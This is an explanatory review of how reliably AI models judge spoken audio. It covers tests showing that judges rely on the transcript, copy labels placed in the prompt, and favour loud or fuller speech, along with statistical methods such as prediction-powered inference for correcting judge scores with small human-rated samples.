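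Leaderboards often give a different kind of interval, which shows how much the ranking would change with other test questions. Hyeon and colleagues calculated one by redrawing their 900 page pairs 20,000 times. For the overall score, which also covers text and images, the leading configuration stayed in first or second place in at least 95% of the draws. But when the researchers used each panel of judges separately instead of averaging all three, the panels disagreed about the winner, and some configurations moved by as many as five places. Redrawing the questions can't reveal this kind of error, because the judges stay the same in every draw. If all of them were too lenient toward one synthetic voice, the intervals would be just as narrow.

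## Does agreement with human scores show that the judge listened to the audio?

Agreement with human scores alone doesn't show that the judge listened to the audio. A judge can match those scores without using the sound if something else in the test, such as the words, correlates with what people heard.

A judge agrees with people when its scores are close to theirs, but its scores are valid only if they depend on the quality they are supposed to measure. Suppose the tone fits the words in 90 of 100 answers, and a judge that reads only the words passes every answer for tone. It agrees with listeners 90% of the time. The developer then installs a new synthesiser that speaks condolences in the tone of an advertisement, and the tone now fits in only 50 answers. The judge still passes all 100, so its agreement drops to 50% and its scores show no difference between the two voices.

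Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, split validity into two measurements. Invariance is the share of irrelevant edits that don't change a judge's verdict, and sensitivity is the share of relevant edits that do. A judge that always gives a 5 has 100% invariance and zero sensitivity. The team tested seven text judges on whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. With invariance held at 90% or more, the judges averaged 94.5% invariance but only 31.9% sensitivity. The team also found that a predictor using only the surface form of two written answers could reproduce 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, the test Zheng and colleagues had used to validate GPT-4.

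### What a judge can do with the words alone

Audio models can do well on listening tests without any audio. Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *All That Glitters Is Not Audio*, tested eight models on three benchmarks with and without the recordings. Without them, the models kept 60–72% of their accuracy. Some questions can be answered from their wording, such as one that asked for the source of a "moo" sound. Guessing also accounts for part of the remaining accuracy. On one benchmark, average accuracy fell from 68.6% to 44.6% without the recordings, but random guessing would have scored 25%, so the models kept about 45% of their advantage over guessing.

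*Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* (2026) found that models detected pain in a voice no better than chance when the sentences were neutral, but were nearly always right when speakers put their pain into words.

Wang, Thebaud and colleagues (2026), in *StanceBench*, ran this kind of comparison on a judge. They used recordings of people, mostly actors, improvising roles such as "friendly" or "aloof", and asked which of two opposite descriptions fitted each speaker. Qwen2.5-Omni did this once from the recordings and once from transcripts. The table shows how often it would score a random speaker with the positive role above one with the negative role, where 0.5 is chance:

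| Quality | From the recording | From the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Empathy | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Warmth | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Attentiveness | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Sincerity | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Social engagement | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Staying calm in conflict | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Yielding or dominating | 0.56 | 0.54 |

The sound helped on seven of the eight qualities, but only by 0.02 to 0.08. Most of what this judge could detect about the speakers was already in the words.

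Correlation with human ratings suggests a larger benefit for warmth, where it fell from 0.81 with the recording to 0.24 with the transcript. But people rated only 122 examples across nine qualities, or about 14 for each, so chance could account for much of that drop. In the same small sample, Granite, which scored text without hearing the audio, had the highest correlation with people of any judge on staying calm in conflict, at 0.97, but its correlation on sincerity was 0.08.

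For some purposes, the words alone may be enough. In *LALM-as-a-Judge*, Ivry and Watanabe (2026) turned 100 harmless spoken dialogues into 24,000 variants, each with one turn rewritten to be harmful at one of five levels of severity. Judges scored the dialogues from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). For each level, the researchers measured how far the average score fell below that of the harmless dialogues, and they used the level with the smallest drop.

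LLaMA 3.1, which read the exact text, had a fall of 0.457. The best audio model had a fall of 0.280 when given both the recording and the exact text, and the best result from a recording alone was about 0.23. When LLaMA read transcripts from speech recognisers instead, its fall was 0.282 to 0.288, even though the recognisers got only 2–5% of the words wrong in the harmful turns. Ivry and Watanabe suggest that a few key words make a turn harmful, so a small mistake can remove the evidence.

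This benchmark favours text judges because GPT-4o wrote the harm into the words. The figures also vary with the set-up. From transcripts, Qwen2-Audio's result was 0.229 in the first comparison but −0.015 in a second comparison in the same paper.

To isolate delivery, the researchers reversed the recordings 160 milliseconds at a time. This made the words unintelligible but kept the rhythm and loudness. Some judges still responded to the delivery, but the effects were below 0.1 and didn't always improve the scores.

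### Copying a label from the prompt

Some set-ups give the judge written help, such as a description of the sound or the output of an emotion classifier. Park, Chan and colleagues tested what six audio judges do when that help is wrong (*Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation*, July 2026).

They used 240 recordings of actors speaking two neutral sentences in eight emotions. A fixed rule swapped each emotion's label for a different one, so that every happy clip, for example, got the same wrong label. The team planted these labels in two ways:

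- **Classifier label:** the judge received the recording along with a written profile, which contained the transcript, descriptions such as "mean pitch is high" and the classifier's supposed verdict.
- **Reference label:** the judge received the recording and a label in one of four places: before the question, after it, in the system instructions or in a hint in the rubric.

| Judge | Correct from recording alone | Correct with wrong classifier label | Correct with right reference label | Repeated wrong reference label, by place |
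|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47% | 10% | 96% | 58–85% |
| GPT-Audio | 29% | 0% | 98% | 45–99% |
| Qwen3-Omni-Instruct | 35% | 0% | 100% | 64–97% |
| Qwen3-Omni-Thinking | 13% | 5% | 25% | 18–57% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 68% | 38% | 83% | 16–41% |
| Voxtral Small | 17% | 0% | 32% | 4–25% |

GPT-Audio's results show how reference labels in the prompt can mislead a validation study. With correct labels, it matched the true emotion 98% of the time, which would look like almost perfect agreement, but from the recordings alone it matched only 29% of the time. When the labels were wrong, it repeated 45% of them if they came after the question and 99% if they were in the rubric.

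Audio Flamingo 3 was the best at recognising emotion from the audio and at resisting wrong classifier labels. Voxtral rarely repeated a wrong reference label, but it also made little use of correct ones, so resisting wrong labels doesn't by itself show that a judge is listening.

The team repeated the test using the language of the recording, which most of the judges identify easily. Four judges were still at least 97% correct when the classifier label was wrong. Park and colleagues conclude that judges copy the classifier when they can't work out the answer from the sound. But the written profile included the transcript, so a judge could tell French from Japanese by reading it. Gemini rejected every wrong language label even without the recording.

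A judge that can hear the answer may still copy the rubric. When the rubric gave a wrong language label without a transcript, most judges rarely repeated it. But Audio Flamingo 3 repeated 89% of the wrong labels, even though it could identify the language from the recording 99% of the time.

The third test measured whether answer order affected the judges' choices. Each judge received 60 pairs of clips, in both orders, and chose the more natural clip. The human ratings within each pair differed by at least a point. Qwen3-Omni-Thinking picked the same position in both orders for every pair, so it was right exactly half the time. Gemini did so on 42% of pairs. On the rest, it chose the clip that people had rated higher about 83% of the time.

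A judge can pass this test on one task and fail it on another. Audio Flamingo 3 always picked the same position when asked which clip was cleaner, but it told angry speech from neutral speech 95% of the time. Results also depended on how the clips were supplied. When asked which speaker matched a reference voice, Gemini picked the same position on 17% of trials if the clips were joined into one recording and on 100% if they were separate files.

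### Louder, fuller and happier speech

A judge can also use the sound but respond to the wrong property of it. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges by changing one property of the speech at a time. Four were models trained to rate speech, and the other two were Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

For loudness, the team turned 80 synthetic recordings up or down by as much as 6 decibels. An increase of 6 decibels doubles the height of the sound wave and changes nothing else. For wording, they synthesised 149 pairs of sentences in which both sentences had the same meaning and voice, but one was concise and the other fuller. For emotion, they used ten people's readings of the same 20 sentences, at equal loudness. Fifteen listeners judged a small sample of the pairs.

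The table shows how often the changed clip beat the original in direct comparisons, counting a tie as half a win. Five of the judges could make such comparisons.

| Changed clip | Judges' average | Range across judges | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 decibels louder | 58% | 54–62% | 61% |
| Fuller wording | 71% | 57–85% | 55% |
| Happy instead of neutral | 53% | 47–60% | 41% |
| Sad instead of neutral | 40% | 33–56% | 22% |

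Clip length alone didn't explain the preference for fuller wording. When the team lengthened the concise clip with silence, the longer version won only 41% of the time against the original. When they lengthened it by repeating its words, it won 46%. Telling Gemini 3.1 Pro to ignore length barely reduced its preference for fuller wording, from 70.1% to 69.5%.

Loudness had much less effect when the judges scored each clip separately. When clips were 6 decibels louder, one judge raised its scores by 0.09 points on a five-point scale, another didn't change them, and neither Gemini model's scores changed by more than chance would explain. A judge could therefore pass a loudness check that uses separate scores and still favour the louder system in a direct comparison. Emotion did affect separate scores, as one judge marked sad readings 0.43 standard deviations below neutral ones and Gemini 3.1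 Pro marked happy readings 0.25 above.

The judges' written reasons rarely mentioned what had changed. The team checked one judge's reasons for its loudness verdicts. None contained "loud", "loudness" or "volume", and all used general terms such as "prosody", "naturalness" or "quality". Repeated speech was easier to notice, but only 6–28% of the reasons mentioned it, depending on the judge.

In one comparison, a judge gave a person's neutral reading a 9 and the same person's sad reading a 2. It correctly described the sad reading as slower and flatter, but called the human speaker "highly artificial and robotic". So a plausible explanation is weak evidence that a judge interpreted the audio correctly. Huo and colleagues only searched for particular words, so a judge may have detected a change without naming it.

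### The same words in a different voice

The clearest test keeps the words the same and changes only how they are spoken. *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, published in August 2026, did this with 189 sentences. A synthetic voice spoke each sentence twice, with a different emotion each time, and the researchers prepared a suitable reply to each version. The judge heard one version at a time and chose between the two replies. A judge that uses only the words picks the same reply for both versions, so it is right exactly half the time.

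A second test varied when the user became frustrated. In conversations of about ten turns, this happened at one of two points, and the right reply addressed whatever had gone wrong at that point. The words before the reply were again the same in both versions.

In another, easier task, the judge heard both versions and matched them with the two replies. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the judge was prompted to pay attention to the user's emotion. Random guessing would score 50% in every column.

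| Judge | Emotion, one version | Emotion, matching | Timing, one version | Timing, matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65.3 | 91.0 | 51.6 | 66.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.1 | 86.0 | 54.5 | 65.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.0 | 74.0 | 53.9 | 62.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.7 | 83.1 | 53.0 | 79.4 |
| Nova 2 Pro | 58.4 | 53.6 | 48.3 | 50.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 55.4 | 54.9 | 52.0 | 52.0 |
| GPT-4o | 53.8 | 55.9 | 49.2 | 51.6 |
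| Voxtral Small | 53.2 | 54.0 | 49.7 | 47.2 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 48.7 | 49.2 | 49.3 | 47.0 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 47.9 | 46.1 | 50.3 | not reported |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 47.1 | 54.1 | 51.1 | 48.4 |
| Median person | 63.0 | not tested | 90.0 | not tested |

Without the reminder about emotion, no judge scored above 55.2% on a single version in either test.

People also found the emotion test hard. Seven students scored between 54% and 72%, so Gemini 3 Pro did about as well as a typical person. But difficulty doesn't explain the judges' low scores on the timing test. All five people who took it scored at least 87.5%, while no judge scored above 54.5% on any version.

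The matching task overstates how reliable a judge is, partly because it provides more evidence. A judge that hears both versions only has to decide which one sounds angrier, say. In a standard model of noisy perception, if d is the distance between the two emotions in units of the judge's noise and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then:

Accuracy when matching = Φ(d / √2)

Accuracy on one version = Φ(d / 2)

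Gemini 3 Pro scored 91.0% on matching, so under this model it should score about 83% on one version. It scored 65.3%, so the extra evidence explains less than half of the gap between its two scores.

A fixed preference for one of the replies could explain some of the rest. When the judge hears a single version, such a preference pulls it toward the same reply whatever the emotion. In matching, the judge has to use both replies, so the preference cancels out. The researchers say the paired replies were balanced in quality, but the median gap in an AI judge's ratings was 1 point out of 5 for both relevance and naturalness, so a preference is still possible.

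In real use, a judge hears a user say something in only one way, so the relevant figure is its accuracy on a single version.

Two extra questions helped locate the failures. In one, the judge had to name the emotion. In the other, it was told the emotion in writing and had to give the right reply. Gemini 3 Pro got the original item wrong 26% of the time even when it had answered both extra questions correctly. GPT-4o more often failed to recognise the emotion. The pattern of failures was much the same with human recordings, so synthetic speech doesn't seem to be the cause.

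These tests measure whether a judge can tell from the user's tone of voice if a reply suits their mood, but not how well the judge scores the reply's delivery.

### When people share the preference

Human raters respond to irrelevant cues too. In Huo and colleagues' test, people preferred the louder clip slightly more often than the judges did. Du and colleagues found that people favour longer replies. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that fake references and rich formatting sway both people and AI judges, whether or not the answer is correct.

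As with length, giving loud speech higher scores is a fault only if the score is meant to measure something else, such as clarity or naturalness.

When people and judges were given the same altered pairs, both preferred louder audio, but the preference for fuller wording was mostly limited to the judges. The 95% interval for people's preference for fuller wording is 46% to 63%, and only one of the five judges falls inside it. The human sample was small, with 12 pairs for loudness and 18 for wording.

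A preference shared by the judge and the human raters can still distort a comparison between systems. Huo and colleagues recommend equalising loudness and trimming silence at the ends before judging, unless the score is meant to reflect those properties. If the raters hear the same adjusted recordings, neither set of scores can reflect those cues. Any drop in agreement compared with the unadjusted recordings then suggests how much of the earlier agreement came from the cues.

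Running the judge without the sound is a different control, which tests whether it relies on the words. Foo and colleagues leave out the audio instead of using a silent recording, because silence can itself change a model's output. In *Almost Human, Except When It Matters*, Mangla (2026) used a stricter version of this control for voice agents. An agent passed only if hearing a call changed its actions more than transcription changed the actions of a text-only system. Of 23 agents, 11 passed.

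If a judge agrees with human scores equally well without the recording, its agreement is not evidence that it listened. It may still have listened, because the words and the voice often point to the same score. Researchers can test whether it listens by using recordings in which the words and the voice point to different scores, or by putting wrong labels in the prompt.

A judge that ignores loudness may also be ignoring everything else, so a test also needs changes that should lower the score. Sayyad and colleagues tested sound quality this way by using damaged recordings, and the judge caught heavy noise but missed clipping.

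## Can human ratings on a small sample correct a judge's errors?

A judge that responds to loudness or wording can still be useful if people rate a sample of the same answers and the team uses those ratings to correct the judge's scores. This works well for averages, such as the mean score of a new voice model, but improves the score of a single answer much less.

### Running the judge again

Running a judge several times on each answer and averaging the scores removes only the error that varies between runs. The two text judges that Tiwari tested varied too little between runs for averaging to help. LLaMA-3-8B's three scores for an answer had an average standard deviation of 0.28 points out of 100, compared with a bias of +23.04. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 0.40 and +9.54. The nine human raters' scores correlated with one another at 0.967 on average, so disagreement among the raters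 doesn't explain the judges' errors.

Adding a second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. Tiwari's two judges correlated with people at 0.275 and 0.340. If their mistakes had been unrelated, they would have correlated with each other at about 0.09 (0.275 × 0.340). They correlated at 0.531, so they shared many mistakes. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) similarly found that averaging several AI judges improved the match with the average human rating only modestly, while adding more people improved it substantially. A single GPT-5 judge matched that average about as well as two people did.

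### Subtracting the bias or fitting a line

The simplest way to correct a judge with human ratings is to measure its signed bias on the rated answers and subtract that from all its scores. But the measured bias is only an estimate, with an average squared error of s²/n, where s is the standard deviation of the judge's errors and n is the number of rated answers. The correction is worth making if the true bias is larger than s/√n, which is about 0.1 points when s = 0.7 and n = 50.

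A fitted line can also correct the spread of the scores:

Corrected score = mean H + b × (J − mean J), where b = r × SD of H / SD of J

When r is below 1, the line also pulls the scores toward the human average. Suppose both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 1 and r is 0.7. The errors have a standard deviation of 0.77 after subtracting the bias and 0.71 after fitting the line. If r is 0.1, fitting the line reduces the standard deviation of the errors from 1.34 to 0.99, but only because it gives every answer a score close to the human average. Giving every answer exactly that average would reduce it to 1.

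As long as b is positive, neither correction changes the order of the answers, so the rank correlation stays the same. At r = 0.7, the limits of agreement are still about ±1.4 points after fitting the line, so a single corrected score remains imprecise.

### Correcting an average

An average is easier to correct, because the judge's errors on single answers partly cancel. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a general method for combining a few human measurements with many machine predictions. To estimate an average score, it adds the average human-minus-judge gap on a rated sample to the judge's average over all the answers:

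Corrected average = (1/N) Σ J + (1/n) Σ (H − J)

The first sum covers all N judged answers, and the second covers the n answers that people also rated. The second term is the judge's signed bias with the sign reversed, so the estimate is the same as subtracting the bias. The method's contribution is a margin of error that is valid however bad the judge is. It comes from this variance:

Variance = variance of J / N + variance of (H − J) / n

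Suppose a judge scores 10,000 answers and gives them an average of 4.2. People rate a random 200 of those answers and give them an average of 3.6, while the judge's average on the same 200 is 4.1. The judge scored the sample 0.5 higher than people did, so we subtract 0.5 from 4.2 to get a corrected average of 3.7.

If both sets of scores have a variance of 1 and r is 0.7, the gap has a variance of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.7 = 0.6. The corrected average then has a variance of 1/10,000 + 0.6/200 = 0.0031. An average of m human ratings has a variance of 1/m, so the corrected average is as precise as about 323 human ratings. (This calculation treats the two samples as separate, as Chen, Guo and Li (2026) do in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*. Because the 200 are among the 10,000 here, the exact figure is about 329.)

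With a judge whose r is only 0.1, the gap has a variance of 1.8, and the corrected average is about as precise as an average of 110 human ratings. The team would do better to ignore the judge and average its 200 human ratings. When the judge's scores and the human ratings have equal variance, this version of the method helps only if r is above about 0.5.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solved this problem by adding a weight, λ:

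Corrected average = mean H + λ × (mean J on all answers − mean J on rated answers)

The part in brackets uses the judge's scores to estimate how much better or worse the full set is than the rated sample. Setting λ to 1 gives the plain method, and setting it to 0 leaves out the judge's scores. The best λ is the slope b of the fitted line divided by (1 + n/N). In the example with r = 0.7, the best λ is 0.69, so the corrected average is 3.6 + 0.69 × 0.1, or about 3.67.

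The table shows how many human ratings the corrected average is worth when people have rated 200 answers:

| r | Plain, 10,000 judged | Best weight, 10,000 judged | Best weight, unlimited judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 110 | 202 | 202 |
| 0.3 | 141 | 219 | 220 |
| 0.5 | 196 | 265 | 267 |
| 0.7 | 323 | 385 | 392 |
| 0.9 | 909 | 971 | 1,053 |

The last column is n / (1 − r²), so for a given n, the number of human ratings a judge can save depends on r, the correlation between its scores and the human ratings. A constant bias doesn't reduce the savings, so a judge that scores every answer 2 points too high saves as many ratings as an unbiased judge with the same r.

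This favours judges of content over judges of delivery and sound. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a rank correlation of 0.86 with people on Telugu quiz answers, which would make 200 rated answers worth about 730. On the audio clarity of Salesforce calls, its correlation with single raters was 0.25, which would make them worth about 213. (Both figures treat rank correlations as if they were Pearson correlations, so they are approximate.)

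An uncorrected average can look much more precise than a corrected one. In the example, the judge's raw average is 4.2, with a 95% interval of only ± 0.02 because it comes from 10,000 scores, but it is about half a point too high. The corrected average is 3.67 ± 0.10, and the 200 human ratings alone give 3.6 ± 0.14.

### Which answers people should rate

The method assumes that the rated answers are a random sample of the answers the judge scored. Having people rate only the calls that the judge scored low, as the Salesforce team suggested, may be good for finding faults, but the gap between human and judge scores on those calls can't correct the average for all calls. A team can sample some kinds of call more heavily if it gives the ratings of those calls less weight in the average to compensate.

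Each system needs its own sample of human-rated answers. In *MTalk-Bench*, GPT-4o Realtime, acting as the judge, ranked Kimi-Audio and Qwen-Omni-Turbo in the opposite order from human raters. Applying the same correction to both systems could not have fixed this, because it would have moved both scores by the same amount.

If two systems answer the same questions, people should rate both answers to each sampled question. The number of human ratings saved then depends on how well the judge's score gap between the two answers correlates with the human score gap. Chen and colleagues point out that this correlation can differ a lot from the judge's ordinary correlation with human scores. A judge that can tell hard questions from easy ones, but not which of two answers is better, would have a fairly high ordinary correlation and still save almost no human ratings.

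Developers also need to keep the rated sample separate from the answers they used to train the judge or improve its prompt. Otherwise, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains, the judge's errors look smaller than they are and the intervals are too narrow. Choosing λ from the same few ratings causes a related problem. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that a common variance estimate is then always lower than the one from human ratings alone, even if the judge is useless.

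A judge that agrees closely with people still needs correcting. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated comparisons between systems with no real difference and ran ordinary statistical tests on biased judges' raw scores. On rating scales, false positives were most common when human–judge agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a level researchers call "almost perfect". A likely reason is that accurate judges have little random error, so even a small bias toward one system becomes statistically significant. With the correction, the false positive rate stayed near the intended 5%.

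### How many ratings a check needs

A judge's bias takes fewer ratings to measure than its correlation. The 95% margin for the bias is 1.96 × s/√n. The table uses an error spread of 0.7 points, about the same as Gemini's in the ORCA study:

| Rated answers | Margin for bias | 95% interval if measured r is 0.6 | Margin for a pass rate of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±0.25 | 0.31 to 0.79 | ±14 points |
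| 50 | ±0.19 | 0.39 to 0.75 | ±11 points |
| 100 | ±0.14 | 0.46 to 0.71 | ±8 points |
| 200 | ±0.10 | 0.50 to 0.68 | ±6 points |
| 400 | ±0.07 | 0.53 to 0.66 | ±4 points |

With 50 answers, a team can tell whether a judge is half a point too lenient, but not whether its correlation with human ratings is 0.4 or 0.7. Measuring a correlation of 0.6 to within about 0.05 would take roughly 630 answers. These figures assume that the answers are independent, so six damaged copies of one call provide less information than six different calls.

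Arawjo recommends at least 30 human ratings per system for a corrected comparison, and sets 15 as the minimum. The simulations also suggest that a judge is worth using if r² is at least 0.4 (an r of about 0.63) and not worth using if r² is below 0.2 (an r of about 0.45). Gemini 2.5 Pro's correlation with single raters on speaking style is 0.640, just above the first threshold, while GPT-4o-audio's is 0.355, below the second.

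Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, calculates how many human ratings a team needs to reach a given precision. To match the precision of 200 human ratings using a judge with an r² of 0.7, people would need to rate 65 answers if the judge scores 2,000. Even with unlimited judged answers, they would need to rate 60, which is 200 × (1 − r²). If r² is only 0.1, having the judge score more answers barely helps. To match the precision of 100 human ratings, people would need to rate 95 answers when the judge scores 200 and 92 when it scores 400.

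It also helps to collect more of the human ratings where the judge is weak. In Kim's example, the judge scores 500 answers of a kind where it predicts human ratings well (r² = 0.8) and 500 of a kind where it predicts them poorly (r² = 0.3). Matching the precision of 200 human ratings used alone takes 33 ratings of the first kind and 61 of the second, 94 in total. By the same formula, rating equal numbers of both kinds would take about 101, only slightly more.

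With a fixed budget, rating many answers once estimates an average more precisely than having several people rate each of a few answers. Suppose single raters correlate at 0.36 and the budget is about 200 ratings. Without a judge, rating 200 answers once gives a margin of ±0.14 points, while having three people rate each of 67 answers gives ±0.18. Some answers still need two or more raters to measure how well people agree.

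### Putting judges on the same scale

*Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a simple rescaling can improve AI judges' scores. The study used 1,636 recorded conversations between strangers, who afterward answered a survey about how well the conversation went. Four AI models scored the conversations from 0 to 10, some from audio and some from transcripts. The best rank correlation with the speakers' own ratings was only 0.32.

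The researchers chose 32 of the conversations as an anchor set. To calibrate a judge, they ran it on this set and rescaled its scores to match the mean and standard deviation of the human scores. They then measured the Wasserstein distance between judge and human scores, which is the average amount the scores would have to move for the two distributions to match. On conversations outside the anchor set, calibration reduced this distance from 0.69 to 0.48. With eight randomly chosen anchors, the distance fell only from 0.70 to 0.64.

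This distance compares only the overall distributions. A judge that randomly assigned the human scores to the wrong conversations would have a distance of zero, so a small distance doesn't mean that the judge is accurate.

The team then applied the same calibration to 200 calls in which a person booked or rescheduled a flight with one of four AI systems or a human agent. The average distance between the judges' score distributions for overall success fell from 1.44 to 0.29. But the judges were still poor at choosing the better of two calls, as this table shows:

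| Method | Completing the task | Sounding human |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among people | 84.2% | 86.7% |
| Best AI judge | 64.7% | 67.2% |
| Always choosing the shorter call | 65.0% | 60.4% |

Rescaling couldn't improve these results, because it doesn't change a judge's ranking of the calls. It made the judges' scores easier to compare with one another, but there is no evidence that it brought them closer to human scores on these calls.

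### Training judges

A judge can rank answers better only if it gets new information or changes how it uses what it hears. Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *SpeechCritic*, tried the first approach and then the second. Their judge hears an English recording and two Japanese versions of it, picks the better version overall, and then picks a winner or declares a tie on each of speaker similarity, emotion, timing, pronunciation and audio faults. Twenty Japanese listeners gave the human verdicts, normally three for each comparison. The researchers used 315 comparisons for development and kept 290 for testing.

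When judging separate qualities, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose a tie 19.8% of the time, while people did so 55.1% of the time. To correct this, the team looked for automatic measurements that predicted the human verdicts, such as the difference in length between each version and the original. They used the 315 comparisons to turn each measurement into probabilities for "first", "second" and "tie", then gave these to Gemini as hints that it could override. No measurement predicted the human verdicts on audio faults, so Gemini got no hints for those.

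| Gemini's result on the test set | Without hints | With hints |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the separate qualities (macro-F1) | 42.3 | 48.5 |
| Average gap from the human tie rate | 35.2 points | 24.8 points |
| Correct overall winner | 71.3% | 69.9% |

Macro-F1 gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies wins for one version, wins for the other, and ties. A single listener would score about 79, so the hints closed only a small part of the gap between the judge and a listener. They made no detectable difference to the choice of overall winner.

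The team then had Gemini label more than 10,000 new comparisons using the hints, and trained the much smaller Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on about 8,000 of them. Qwen's accuracy on the overall winner rose from 13.1% to 69.5%, close to Gemini's. It started so low mainly because it kept declaring ties when the rules didn't allow them. Training on the full set gave worse results than training on 80% of it. The best version, after further training, reached 73.9%. It was right on 85.9% of the comparisons where the listeners were unanimous, but on only 56.9% where they were split.

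Ge and colleagues trained their judge, SageLM, on about 320,000 examples without using human ratings as training labels. For content, they used synthetic voices to read aloud written answers that GPT-4 had already rated. For delivery, they paired a recording that followed the user's instruction with one that didn't, such as a happy voice and a sad voice when the user had asked for a happy one. Training on content alone lowered a smaller version's accuracy on delivery from 37.8% to 30.0%. Adding 4,270 delivery examples raised it to 93.4%.

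SageLM's judgements of content matched the human-checked labels 82.79% of the time, with half credit for partial matches, compared with 75.37% for GPT-4o reading transcripts. The test examples came from the same dataset as the training examples, which probably favoured SageLM. A better test used replies from two real spoken-language models, Kimi-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni, to unfamiliar questions. SageLM agreed with people 87.97% of the time on these replies, and GPT-4o 69.30%. The speech recogniser had made many mistakes on Kimi-Audio's replies, which unfairly lowered GPT-4o's ratings of them.

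Training a judge doesn't remove the need to correct its averages. *REAL* (2026) describes a trained judge that compares how lifelike synthetic voices sound. The judge ranked four systems in the same order as people did, and the win rates it gave them correlated with the human ones at 0.96. But it underestimated one system's win rate by 14.6 percentage points and overestimated another's by 13.4. Correcting both errors would again require a separate rated sample for each system.

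### When a correction expires

A correction applies to one version of a judge, scoring one kind of answer with one rubric. If the judge model changes, the old correction may be badly wrong, as shown by the shift in audio-clarity scores after the Salesforce team changed models. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes keeping a fixed set of answers with human scores and regularly running the judge on it. Because the answers and human scores never change, any shift in the results must come from the judge.

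This check can't detect a change in the answers that the judge scores in normal use. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that an unchanged judge can stop agreeing with people when users behave differently or new kinds of cases appear. Even improving the voice agent can make a correction outdated if the judge is lenient on poor answers and strict on good ones.

Detecting this takes new human ratings. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a team that had people rate about 300 AI-written texts every week, with extra weight on newer items. During a large online test, the judge stayed within the range of human disagreement every week, so the team never had to adjust it. The reviewers still found recurring faults that did not show up in the agreement scores.

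Refitting an old correction may not work either. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) tested recalibration after the judge version changed. Recalibration helped modestly with Qwen judges but made the errors worse with Gemma judges, because the anchor answers differed too much from the answers to be scored.

The safest approach is to rate a new random sample for each report, so that the correction is always based on the answers it applies to. But five-minute calls take 6 to 8 minutes each to rate, so one person would need 20 to 27 hours to rate 200 of them.
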